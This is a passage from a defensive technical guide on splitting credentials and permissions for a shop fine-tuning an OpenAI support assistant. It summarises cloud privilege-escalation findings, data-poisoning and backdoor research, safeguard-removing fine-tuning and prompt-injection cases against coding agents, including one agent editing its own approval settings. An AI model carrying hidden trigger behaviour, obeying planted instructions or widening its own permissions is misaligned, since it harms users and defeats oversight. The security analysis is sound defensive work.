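3. A training script takes the ID from the list and starts the job with fixed settings.
4. A test program asks the new model about refunds, returns addresses and similar facts, and compares the answers with the shop's stored policies.
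5. The organisation's owner shares the model with the production project.
6. A second employee approves the change of model ID in the chat service's settings.

| Credential | Permission | What a thief could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export script's | Files, Write, in the training project | Upload a file that no job uses without an employee's approval |
| Training script's | Fine-tuning, Write, in the training project | Train on existing files or cancel jobs |
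| Test program's | Request answers in the training project | Question unreleased models |
| Owner's admin key | Manage the organisation | Create keys to upload and train, then share the result |
| Settings account | None at OpenAI | Switch the assistant to another model that the production project can use |
| Chat service's | Request answers in the production project | Question the released model |

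The admin key is the most dangerous of these, because a thief could use it to get the other OpenAI permissions. But the thief still couldn't change which model the chat service calls, so no single credential can both alter the data and release the model. The shop should create the admin key on the day of a release and revoke it afterwards.

Each script can have its own service account and use workload identity federation instead of stored keys. But if the scripts and the chat service's settings are in one code repository, anyone who can change its main branch without a review can rewrite all of them. The shop should require reviews or use separate repositories.

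Role changes at OpenAI can take up to 30 minutes to apply, so during an attack the shop should revoke the keys and cancel the fine-tuning job before changing roles.

### Jobs with more access than the people who start them

A split like this can fail on a cloud platform if a training job has more permissions than the employee who starts it. AWS's *Service roles* warns about this with the example of Alice, an employee who isn't allowed to query a custom model. If she can pass Bedrock a role that is allowed to query it, she may be able to get around her own restriction.

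Let U be the permissions that Alice has herself, and A₁ to Aₖ the permissions of each role she can pass to a job. The most she can do, directly or through a job, is

U ∪ A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ

Scopes on an OpenAI key can only narrow what its owner may do, whereas each role Alice can pass to a job may add to what she can do. If the job runs only the provider's training program, she can use the role only for what that program does, but if she can supply the code, she can use all of the role's permissions.

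Unit 42 demonstrated the second case on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models (The Hacker News, 2024). *ModeLeak* describes an attack that started with a single permission, aiplatform.customJobs.create, which let the researchers run a training job with their own code. Google ran the job under a service agent, an identity it manages on the customer's behalf. The code obtained the agent's credentials, which let the researchers read, change and delete all the project's storage buckets and read all its tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. If the shop had trained its model there, a thief with the training script's credential could also have altered the training data despite the split.

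The researchers also deployed a malicious model in a test project. It ran under an identity with read-only access, which let them copy every other deployed model in the project. They also copied the adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model, although Google had disabled the export button for such models. Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 advises companies to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, and to keep testing separate from production.

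After those fixes, XM Cyber, another security company, found that users with minimal permissions could take over service agents through two other parts of Vertex AI, one for running AI agents and one for spreading work across many machines. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) attributes the problem to insecure default settings, so customers have to check what their service agents can access.

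An attacker may not need an account in the victim's project. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in two versions of Google's Vertex AI library for Python. When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, the library built a predictable bucket name from the project's ID and region. If a bucket with that name already existed, the library used it without checking who owned it. An attacker could create the bucket first and receive the victim's model.

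In Unit 42's test, Google's service read the uploaded file about 2.5 seconds after it arrived, but the researchers' program replaced it in 1.4 seconds. The new file ran their code when the victim deployed the model. No permission in the victim's project would have stopped this, because the library had put the file in someone else's bucket. Google added random characters to the bucket name in March 2026 and an ownership check in April. Unit 42 still advises customers to name their own bucket.

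On Bedrock, the shop's main protection is a narrow service role. According to AWS's *Model customization access and security*, the role needs to read the training and validation data and write the output. AWS describes SageMaker's ready-made permissions as restricting which roles a user can pass, partly by role name, so a role with "SageMaker" in its name may qualify. A name doesn't limit what a role can do, so the shop shouldn't give a powerful role a matching name.

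### How many poisoned examples it takes

The split doesn't stop a hostile ticket that the export script collects during a normal export. The damage such tickets can do depends partly on how many an attacker needs. Researchers have mostly studied this with backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the prompt.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger word. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which was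 trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

That result doesn't apply directly to the shop because it concerns pretraining, in which a developer builds a model from a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. But the team also ran smaller fine-tuning tests, including some with GPT-3.5 Turbo through the OpenAI API. In one test, the model learned to answer in German when the prompt contained the trigger.

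| | Main experiments | GPT-3.5 Turbo test | The shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | From scratch | Fine-tuning through an API | Fine-tuning through an API |
| Size of the data | 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | One month of tickets |
| Poisoned items needed | 250 (100 failed) | 50 to 90 | Unknown |
| What the attacker writes | Whole documents | Questions and answers | Customers' messages |
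| What the model learns | Gibberish | Answers in German | Perhaps a wrong returns address |

With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German on more than 80% of prompts containing the trigger, whether the file had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The exact numbers are uncertain because each setting was run only one to three times. In files of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate from the lowest to the highest value tested cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The shop's training script should therefore fix the learning rate, because someone who can raise it needs fewer poisoned examples.

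Souly and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. One version, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, answered 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of them without it. This model would probably pass a safety test that doesn't include the trigger.

In these tests, the researchers controlled both the question and the answer in each poisoned example. A thief with the export script's credential could do the same, as could a contractor who supplies training data. But a customer who sends in a ticket writes only the question. To teach the model a wrong address, the customer would have to get the shop to give that address in dozens of resolved tickets. A human employee probably wouldn't give it, but the assistant might if somebody had poisoned its memory. The shop should therefore train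 only on replies that its staff wrote or whose facts match its stored policies.

If the number of poisoned examples stays constant, larger files are also harder to inspect. The employee who approves the file would have to read about 14 of 1,000 examples, 140 of 10,000 or 1,400 of 100,000 to have an even chance of seeing at least one of 50 poisoned ones. She would also have to recognise it. A program that searches for phrases repeated across many tickets could help find an unusual trigger, but not an ordinary phrase such as "coffee machine".

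Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In one Llama test where the poisoned examples came first, the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. A shop with 3,000 tickets a month would need nearly three years to collect that many. Starting each month from OpenAI's original model would work better than continuing from last month's version, because an old error would carry over only if the bad tickets were also in the new file.

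Training aimed at the bad behaviour works much faster. In poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. But the shop could do this training only after discovering what the model had learned.

Anthropic cautions that the main experiments tested a low-stakes backdoor, and that it's unclear whether larger models or more harmful behaviours would follow the same pattern. It also argues that attackers already found it harder to get their text into a training set than to produce enough of it. The permission to upload files and the choice of which tickets to export therefore matter more to a fine-tuning customer than the size of the file.

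### A customer who wants the safeguards gone

An attacker who owns the account may try to fine-tune a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024) describes tests in which ten explicitly harmful training examples overrode many of the safeguards in two models. This cost $0.20 on OpenAI's API. The tuned models also answered kinds of harmful requests that weren't in the training data, so the researchers inferred that the training had broadly removed the safeguards rather than taught new behaviour. Training data that content filters didn't flag also overrode safeguards.

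Those tests are old, and providers have changed their models and checks since. But *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned training data even with moderation systems in place. In tests of 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were significantly more susceptible.

Key scopes can't prevent this or other misuse by paying customers, because the customer sets the scopes. Splitting the work between credentials doesn't help either if one person controls them all. If an honest company gives the credentials to different employees, though, the split can stop one employee from doing this alone, because a colleague would see the training file and someone else would release the model.

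The provider can screen the training data. Microsoft checks the file's format and also fails a job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, telling the customer which categories caused the failure. In 2025 threads on the OpenAI Developer Community, customers complained that OpenAI had rejected their files as unsafe, including one file that had reportedly passed OpenAI's public moderation tool. The shop's file might be rejected too if its tickets include threats from angry customers. Naming the failed categories helps honest customers fix their data, but it also shows dishonest ones what to disguise. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this check, so repeated attempts cost little, although a run of failures on one account is a warning sign.

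The provider can also test the finished model, as OpenAI and Microsoft both do before customers can deploy it. Because this tests the model's behaviour, it can catch cases where training data looked harmless but weakened the model's refusals. It is less likely to catch harmful behaviour that a customer has hidden behind a trigger. OpenAI also asks customers to run their own evaluations, but a customer who wanted the safeguards gone has no reason to report the result.

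Finally, the provider can choose its customers by checking identities or opening fine-tuning only to accounts with a track record. A banned customer may still be able to download an open model and train it on their own machine, where no provider screens the data or tests the result.

### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI narrowed its list of fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026 and again on 2 July. It did not give a reason in its announcement or describe the closure as a security measure. A customer who posted the notice on OpenAI's forum, under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money. The table lists the last step of the closure and two other OpenAI shutdowns that affect the shop.

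| Date | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI shuts down tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI shuts down Evals, its tool for testing models |
| 6 January 2027 | No customer can create new self-serve fine-tuning jobs |

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide tells customers to set up evaluations before training, but Evals closes five weeks before the last training jobs. To keep training until January, the shop needs its own test program or another tool. OpenAI suggests Promptfoo.

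After 6 January, the shop can't correct a tuned model with further training. If it discovers in February that the assistant has learned a wrong address, it can add the right one to the instructions, though the model may not follow it, or switch to an older version or an untuned model. The shop should therefore keep a record of earlier model IDs and the training file each came from. It can also remove fine-tuning permissions from its roles and delete the training script's credential. If nothing else in the training project needs the uploaded tickets, it should delete those too.

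## What scoping costs to run

After OpenAI ends fine-tuning, the shop can remove the fine-tuning permission from its roles with a few clicks. Checking whether another program still needs the permission takes longer, and often the shop finds out only when that program stops working. Unexpected failures like this make up much of the burden of narrow access. The rest is maintaining the extra keys, servers and rules.

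### Keys that refuse legitimate requests

Giving an OpenAI key exactly one permission has been difficult. In the forum thread *Missing scopes*, a restricted key failed and an "All" key worked. Whether a restricted key worked depended on the order in which its creator changed the settings. It worked if she first set the whole "Model Capabilities" group to "Request" and then switched off the endpoints she didn't want, but failed if she switched on only the endpoints she wanted. The settings page showed "Mixed" in both cases. The organisation owner who started another thread, *API key permissions not working correctly*, had the same problem and guessed that the group setting also turns on a hidden permission, which stays on when the visible ones are switched off.

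If so, some keys can do more than the settings page shows. According to a reply in *Restricted API key misses model.request scope*, chat completions have their own narrower scope, so they don't need model.request. A key that kept model.request might still generate images after its creator switched images off. Nobody in these threads tested this. The shop can test a new key by sending one request that should succeed and one that should fail.

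The person who started that last thread eventually found a different cause. The key worked when they called OpenAI directly but failed through Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, so they suspected the framework was doing something else in the background. To write a narrow scope, an administrator has to know every call the software makes, including calls by libraries she didn't write, and an update can add new calls.

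Setting a key's permissions to All avoids having to investigate which scope is missing. In *Restricted API key and scopes for Responses API*, a user enabled every individual scope, still got a refusal, and succeeded only with an unrestricted key. Portkey, which sells a gateway, suggests an All key in its guide to the error. An All key does little harm if its owner already has a narrow role, so an organization should narrow the role before anyone widens the key.

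### Refusals that have nothing to do with the key

*Intermittent 401 scope errors on key with "All" permissions* (2026) describes a company whose application had run for months without trouble. On 11 April 2026 it received thousands of refusals in a short period, each for a missing scope, although its key had every permission and nobody had changed it. Other customers reported the same problem. One had sent 4,950 requests, and the few that failed usually worked on a second try.

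OpenAI traced the 401 errors to timeouts. Pingoru's *Elevated 401 errors for API endpoints* (2026) reports that the incident lasted about 36 hours, from the evening of 12 April to the morning of 14 April. OpenAI hasn't explained the details, but the permission check probably timed out and the server refused the request. Refusing was the safe choice, but the error message wrongly indicated a problem with the key.

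Some customers responded by replacing their keys, which helped for a while or not at all. Runbear's *Elevated errors for OpenAI Assistants-based agents* (2026) told the company's customers to leave their keys and permissions alone. This was good advice because a customer who widens a role during an outage may never narrow it again. False refusals also make it harder to notice real ones, such as when a hijacked agent is refused access to training files. Before changing a key, a customer should retry the same request, because if it works, the key has the permission.

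### What a withdrawn role can still do

Role changes at OpenAI can take half an hour to apply. If a project owner resigns and an administrator removes her role at 2 pm, she may still be able to read the ticket files, upload new ones and start a training job until 2:30. If she spends as fast as METR's thief did, that half hour would cost about $600.

OpenAI also lets project owners create service accounts. These have their own roles, so if she created one at 2:10, its broad default key would keep working after she lost her role. Project members can't create service accounts, which is a good reason to have few owners. Revoking the owner's keys before removing her role wouldn't stop her from creating one, because she could still use the dashboard without a key. The administrator should therefore check for new accounts and keys half an hour later.

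Large companies often sync their staff groups to OpenAI from a central directory. OpenAI gives the same 30-minute limit for this syncing, and any delay in the company's own directory adds to the wait.

The wait can also lead engineers to grant too much access. An engineer might create a narrow role, try it after five minutes and get a refusal, then switch to the member role, try again 20 minutes later and succeed. She may conclude that the assistant needs the member role, although the narrow one might also have worked by then.

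### Replacing a key without an outage

Companies often leave a leaked key active because they're afraid that revoking it will stop an important system, as Security Ledger (2026) reports. The fear is reasonable if nobody knows which programs use the key. An outage happens when an administrator revokes the old key while some program still has it loaded, and overlapping the two keys prevents this:

1. The administrator creates a second key with the same permissions.
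2. She puts it wherever the programs load their key, and restarts any program that reads the key only when it starts.
3. She watches the old key until nobody has used it for longer than the longest normal gap between uses.
4. She revokes the old key.

For the chat service, one day without requests on the old key is enough to show that it is no longer in use. The training script runs only once a month, so even a week without requests doesn't show this, and the administrator should either wait for the next run or start a harmless one by hand. Overlap is only for routine replacement, because it leaves the old key working. If a thief has the key, the shop should revoke it immediately, even though the assistant will be offline until the new key is in place.

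Software can do some of this work. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that PayPal runs between its staff's programs and several model providers. The gateway stores provider credentials for reuse. If a provider returns a 401 or 403 error, the gateway discards the stored copy and can fetch the current one for a later request. A false refusal like those in April would then cause only an extra lookup.

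GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that owners rarely revoke leaked credentials. The company, which searches code for leaked secrets, retested the credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026. At that pace, the number still working would take more than seven years to halve. Of the credentials found in 2025, 77% still work, compared with 70% from 2024 and 66% from 2023. If these groups are comparable, owners who don't revoke a leaked key within a few months usually don't revoke it at all.

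These figures count leaked credentials, so they don't show what share of companies relies on long-lived keys or how much each key can do. GitGuardian also reports that long-lived secrets account for 60% of the policy breaches it found and duplicated secrets for 16%. But one company can have hundreds of breaches, and GitGuardian sells tools to fix them. The retest also leaves out credentials that GitGuardian can't check automatically, which it says make up about 46% of critical secrets.

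### One key per program

Teams that avoid creating new keys tend to share old ones. Red Hat describes a developer whose personal token ends up in an automated pipeline, where it stays after she moves to another team. A different team creates a service account with too much access, shares it between pipelines and forgets about it, and nobody knows whose budget pays for the traffic.

Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform gives each developer a separate key and ties it to a subscription, which sets the models the key can call, the number of tokens it can use and how the platform tracks its usage. Separate keys and quotas make it easy to see who used what, but they can waste capacity. If a provider allows a team 300 requests a minute and an administrator gives each of its three developers 100, one who needs 200 has to wait even while the other two are idle.

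The number of keys grows by multiplication. With a applications, p providers and e environments (such as testing and production), a company that gives every combination its own key has

K = a × p × e

A company with 300 applications, three providers and two environments would have 1,800 keys if each application had a separate key for each provider and environment. Replacing every key every 90 days, at 20 minutes per replacement, would take about 2,400 hours a year, more than a full-time job. At the same rate, the shop's six OpenAI credentials would take about eight hours a year.

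A gateway changes the multiplication to an addition. Each application needs one internal credential per environment, and only the gateway holds provider credentials, so

K = a × e + p × e

The imaginary company then has 606 credentials, six of them provider keys. PayPal's gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, none of which needs a provider's key. For models on cloud platforms, the gateway uses its own workload identity, so PayPal doesn't have to store keys for them.

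### What a gateway adds to the wait

PayPal tested its gateway with a fake model that always took 110 milliseconds to respond. At up to 2,262 requests a second, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Sasidharan and colleagues note that all the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could check it from memory, and that they didn't count the time spent processing answers. The gateway would probably add somewhat more to real requests. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a relay running in protected memory added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, and the same relay without the protection added 3.7 milliseconds.

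Looking up a caller on another server takes longer than deciding what the caller may do. The access check in *Securing the Agent* (2026) added about 19 milliseconds to a document search, of which about 14 were spent contacting the authorisation server and less than one applying the policy. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports at most 0.03 milliseconds for a decision that a gateway makes itself, compared with 53 milliseconds for one that requires a lookup in a cloud registry. Ten 19-millisecond checks would add about a fifth of a second to an agent's task, while a single answer from a hosted model takes several seconds.

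Tests against real providers are less clear, because the provider's speed varies by more than the gateway adds. ComputeSDK's *OpenAI (Direct)* gives a median wait of 643 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer for direct calls over an open connection. The wait was 699 milliseconds in ComputeSDK's *Pydantic AI Gateway* and 1,461 in ComputeSDK's *LLMgateway*, which is 818 more than the direct call. LLM Gateway's *Ranked #1 on an Independent AI Gateway Benchmark*, the vendor's account of an August run of the same benchmark, gives a difference of only 14 milliseconds for what appears to be the same product, with 629 through the gateway and 615 directly.

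Delays get much worse when too few copies of a gateway are running. In LiteLLM's test of voice connections with a fake model, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 630 milliseconds with two copies and 150 with four. The gateway's logs may not show these delays in full, because LiteLLM's *Latency Overhead Troubleshooting* explains that the timer starts only when the gateway begins to handle a request. The log may therefore record a 20-second wait as 10 seconds. LiteLLM (2026) also describes a faulty setting that cut the throughput of Pfizer's gateway by about 48% without producing any HTTP errors in the application's logs.

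### When the gateway fails

An application that can reach models only through a gateway stops working when the gateway does. OpenRouter (2026) had two such outages in February, of 38 and 35 minutes. It normally checks customers' keys against a cache, a fast copy of the records in its database. On 17 February the cache dropped its connections, and about 20% of requests failed. The cache was empty when it recovered, so every request needed a database lookup. The database couldn't keep up, and 80 to 90% of requests failed for the next 25 minutes.

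OpenRouter returned many of these failures as error 401, "User not found", and some customers spent time checking valid keys. The first repair missed the cause because a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overload a service, was under way at the same time, and the cache failed again two days later. OpenRouter now returns error 503, "service unavailable", and limits how fast the cache refills.

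Providers have the same weak point inside their own systems. OpenAI (2026) describes an hour-long incident in July, when maintenance removed a database copy that an internal identity service relied on. Some ChatGPT users couldn't load their conversations, and some Codex requests failed.

A gateway's owner has to decide in advance what happens when each part fails. PayPal's gateway refuses requests if the service that checks identity and policy is down, but keeps serving them if the service that collects measurements is down. If a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps the last working version. New spending rules first run in shadow mode, in which the gateway records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it. PayPal reports 99.999% availability by its own measure. If that meant ordinary uptime, it would allow about five minutes of downtime a year. OpenRouter's two outages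 together lasted almost 14 times that long.

PayPal's system for this has about 52,000 lines of code, plus about 35,000 lines of tests. A small company would have to use someone else's gateway, which would then hold the company's provider keys, with the risks seen in the OpenCode and Braintrust breaches. The shop has one application and one provider, so a gateway would add a server to maintain without removing any keys.

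### Who writes the rules for a typed sentence

PayPal's administrators can write rules about models and budgets because those rules don't depend on the task. Tool permissions do, so they are harder to write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with an Android app. The app's developer lists the permissions it needs, the user sees them when installing it, and anyone with the code can check whether the list is reasonable. When a user types a request to an agent, no developer has listed the permissions it needs, and there is no finished program to check a list against.

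In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab or the browser. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent still needs to read it but no longer needs to write. The system could clear the agent's memory of the conversation and work out new permissions from the new request alone. That's secure, but the agent no longer has the context of the earlier task. If the system keeps the conversation, text that strangers wrote in the issue could influence the new permissions.

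The issue might also mention that it depends on another issue, which a helpful agent would read even though the user never mentioned it. An attacker could write a sentence of the same form that sends the agent to a private page. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the two sentences differ in who supplied the instruction and how far it extends the task, and that current agents can't reliably tell where an instruction came from.

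Each obvious author of the rules has a weakness:

- Users tire of approving actions. In one attack, a malicious ticket made the code editor Cursor leak secrets, but this worked only because the developer had turned off the approval step.
- Developers overlook things. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which tests a network connection. Attackers could hide a stolen key in the address that it looked up.
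- Agents can't be trusted with their own rules. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, so a planted instruction could add commands to the list that ran without approval.
- A prediction model can be too strict, as Noyan's was for about a fifth of tasks.

Christodorescu and colleagues want rules written in a formal language so that a program could calculate how each new rule changes the agent's total access. They present this as an open research problem.

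Until somebody solves this problem, the work can be divided. At PayPal, platform administrators set limits for the whole company, and each business unit's administrators can adjust their own limits within them. When a change needs approval, its author can't approve it. For single tasks, website owners can help because they know which requests change something. ceLLMate, a system for browser agents, uses this information. It applies its rules to the requests the browser sends, because a rule about mouse clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. In the shop, the engineer who maintains the refund tool is well placed to write the refund rules because she knows what each request does.

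### Three designs for the support assistant

The shop could give its chat service, test program and training scripts one shared key, a separate key for each function, or short-lived tokens that a program issues for each task.

| | One shared key | One key per function | Federated tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setup | One key set to All | Two projects, and a service account, a role and a key for each program | The same projects, accounts and roles, plus an identity provider, mappings, and a program that chooses permissions for each task |
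| Upkeep | One key to replace, in every program at once | Several keys to replace, one program at a time | Mappings and task rules to update when a program or tool changes |
| What can take the assistant offline | Revoking the key after a leak from any program | A wrong scope, or revoking the chat key | A failure of the identity provider or of the program that issues tokens |
| What a thief with the chat service's credentials gets | Ticket files, training jobs, and every model the project allows | Answers from the permitted model | Answers from the permitted model and one customer's records |
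| For how long | Until the shop revokes the key | Until the shop revokes the key | Minutes |

Moving from the first design to the second removes the most access for the least work. An administrator can do it in an afternoon, mostly spent waiting for role changes and testing the keys. After the move, a leak from the test program no longer takes the assistant offline.

Per-task tokens help less with OpenAI than the table suggests. Every conversation there needs the same permission, to request an answer, so a token for a parcel question would grant the same access as one for a refund. The benefit comes from the shop's own order, refund and email tools, which would have to check the token and refuse requests about other customers. Even then, a thief who controls the chat service could start new tasks and receive a token for each.

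The extra systems can fail too. If OpenAI and the identity provider each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the assistant will be down for about 86 minutes in a 30-day month, compared with 43 if it depends on OpenAI alone. Longer-lived tokens would let the assistant keep running through a short identity provider outage, but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

A small team should use one key per function, a custom role on each service account and a hard spending cap on each project. The training script can use federation from the start because GitHub already gives it an identity. The support agent reads text from strangers and can issue refunds, which would normally justify per-task tokens. But the shop can get most of that protection by having the refund tool itself check the login, the order and the amount.

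The team also has to keep track of its own staff's roles. OpenAI's example for a small team gives the core staff an organisation-wide role that lets them request answers and read and write files. Organisation roles apply in every project, so the core staff's keys might be able to read the customers' tickets wherever the shop stored them. That's acceptable if they all handle tickets anyway. Contractors should get roles only in the projects they work on, as OpenAI advises.

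For a large company, replacing keys by hand costs more than building a system that makes it unnecessary. The company should use federation wherever a provider supports it, and a gateway for providers that offer only fixed keys. Per-task tokens are worth the effort for agents that read outsiders' text and can spend money, change records or send data out. The company can make these changes in stages. PayPal put a new proxy in front of its existing service, then moved authentication, credentials and spending rules behind it one at a time, so none of its hundreds of applications had to change its integration.
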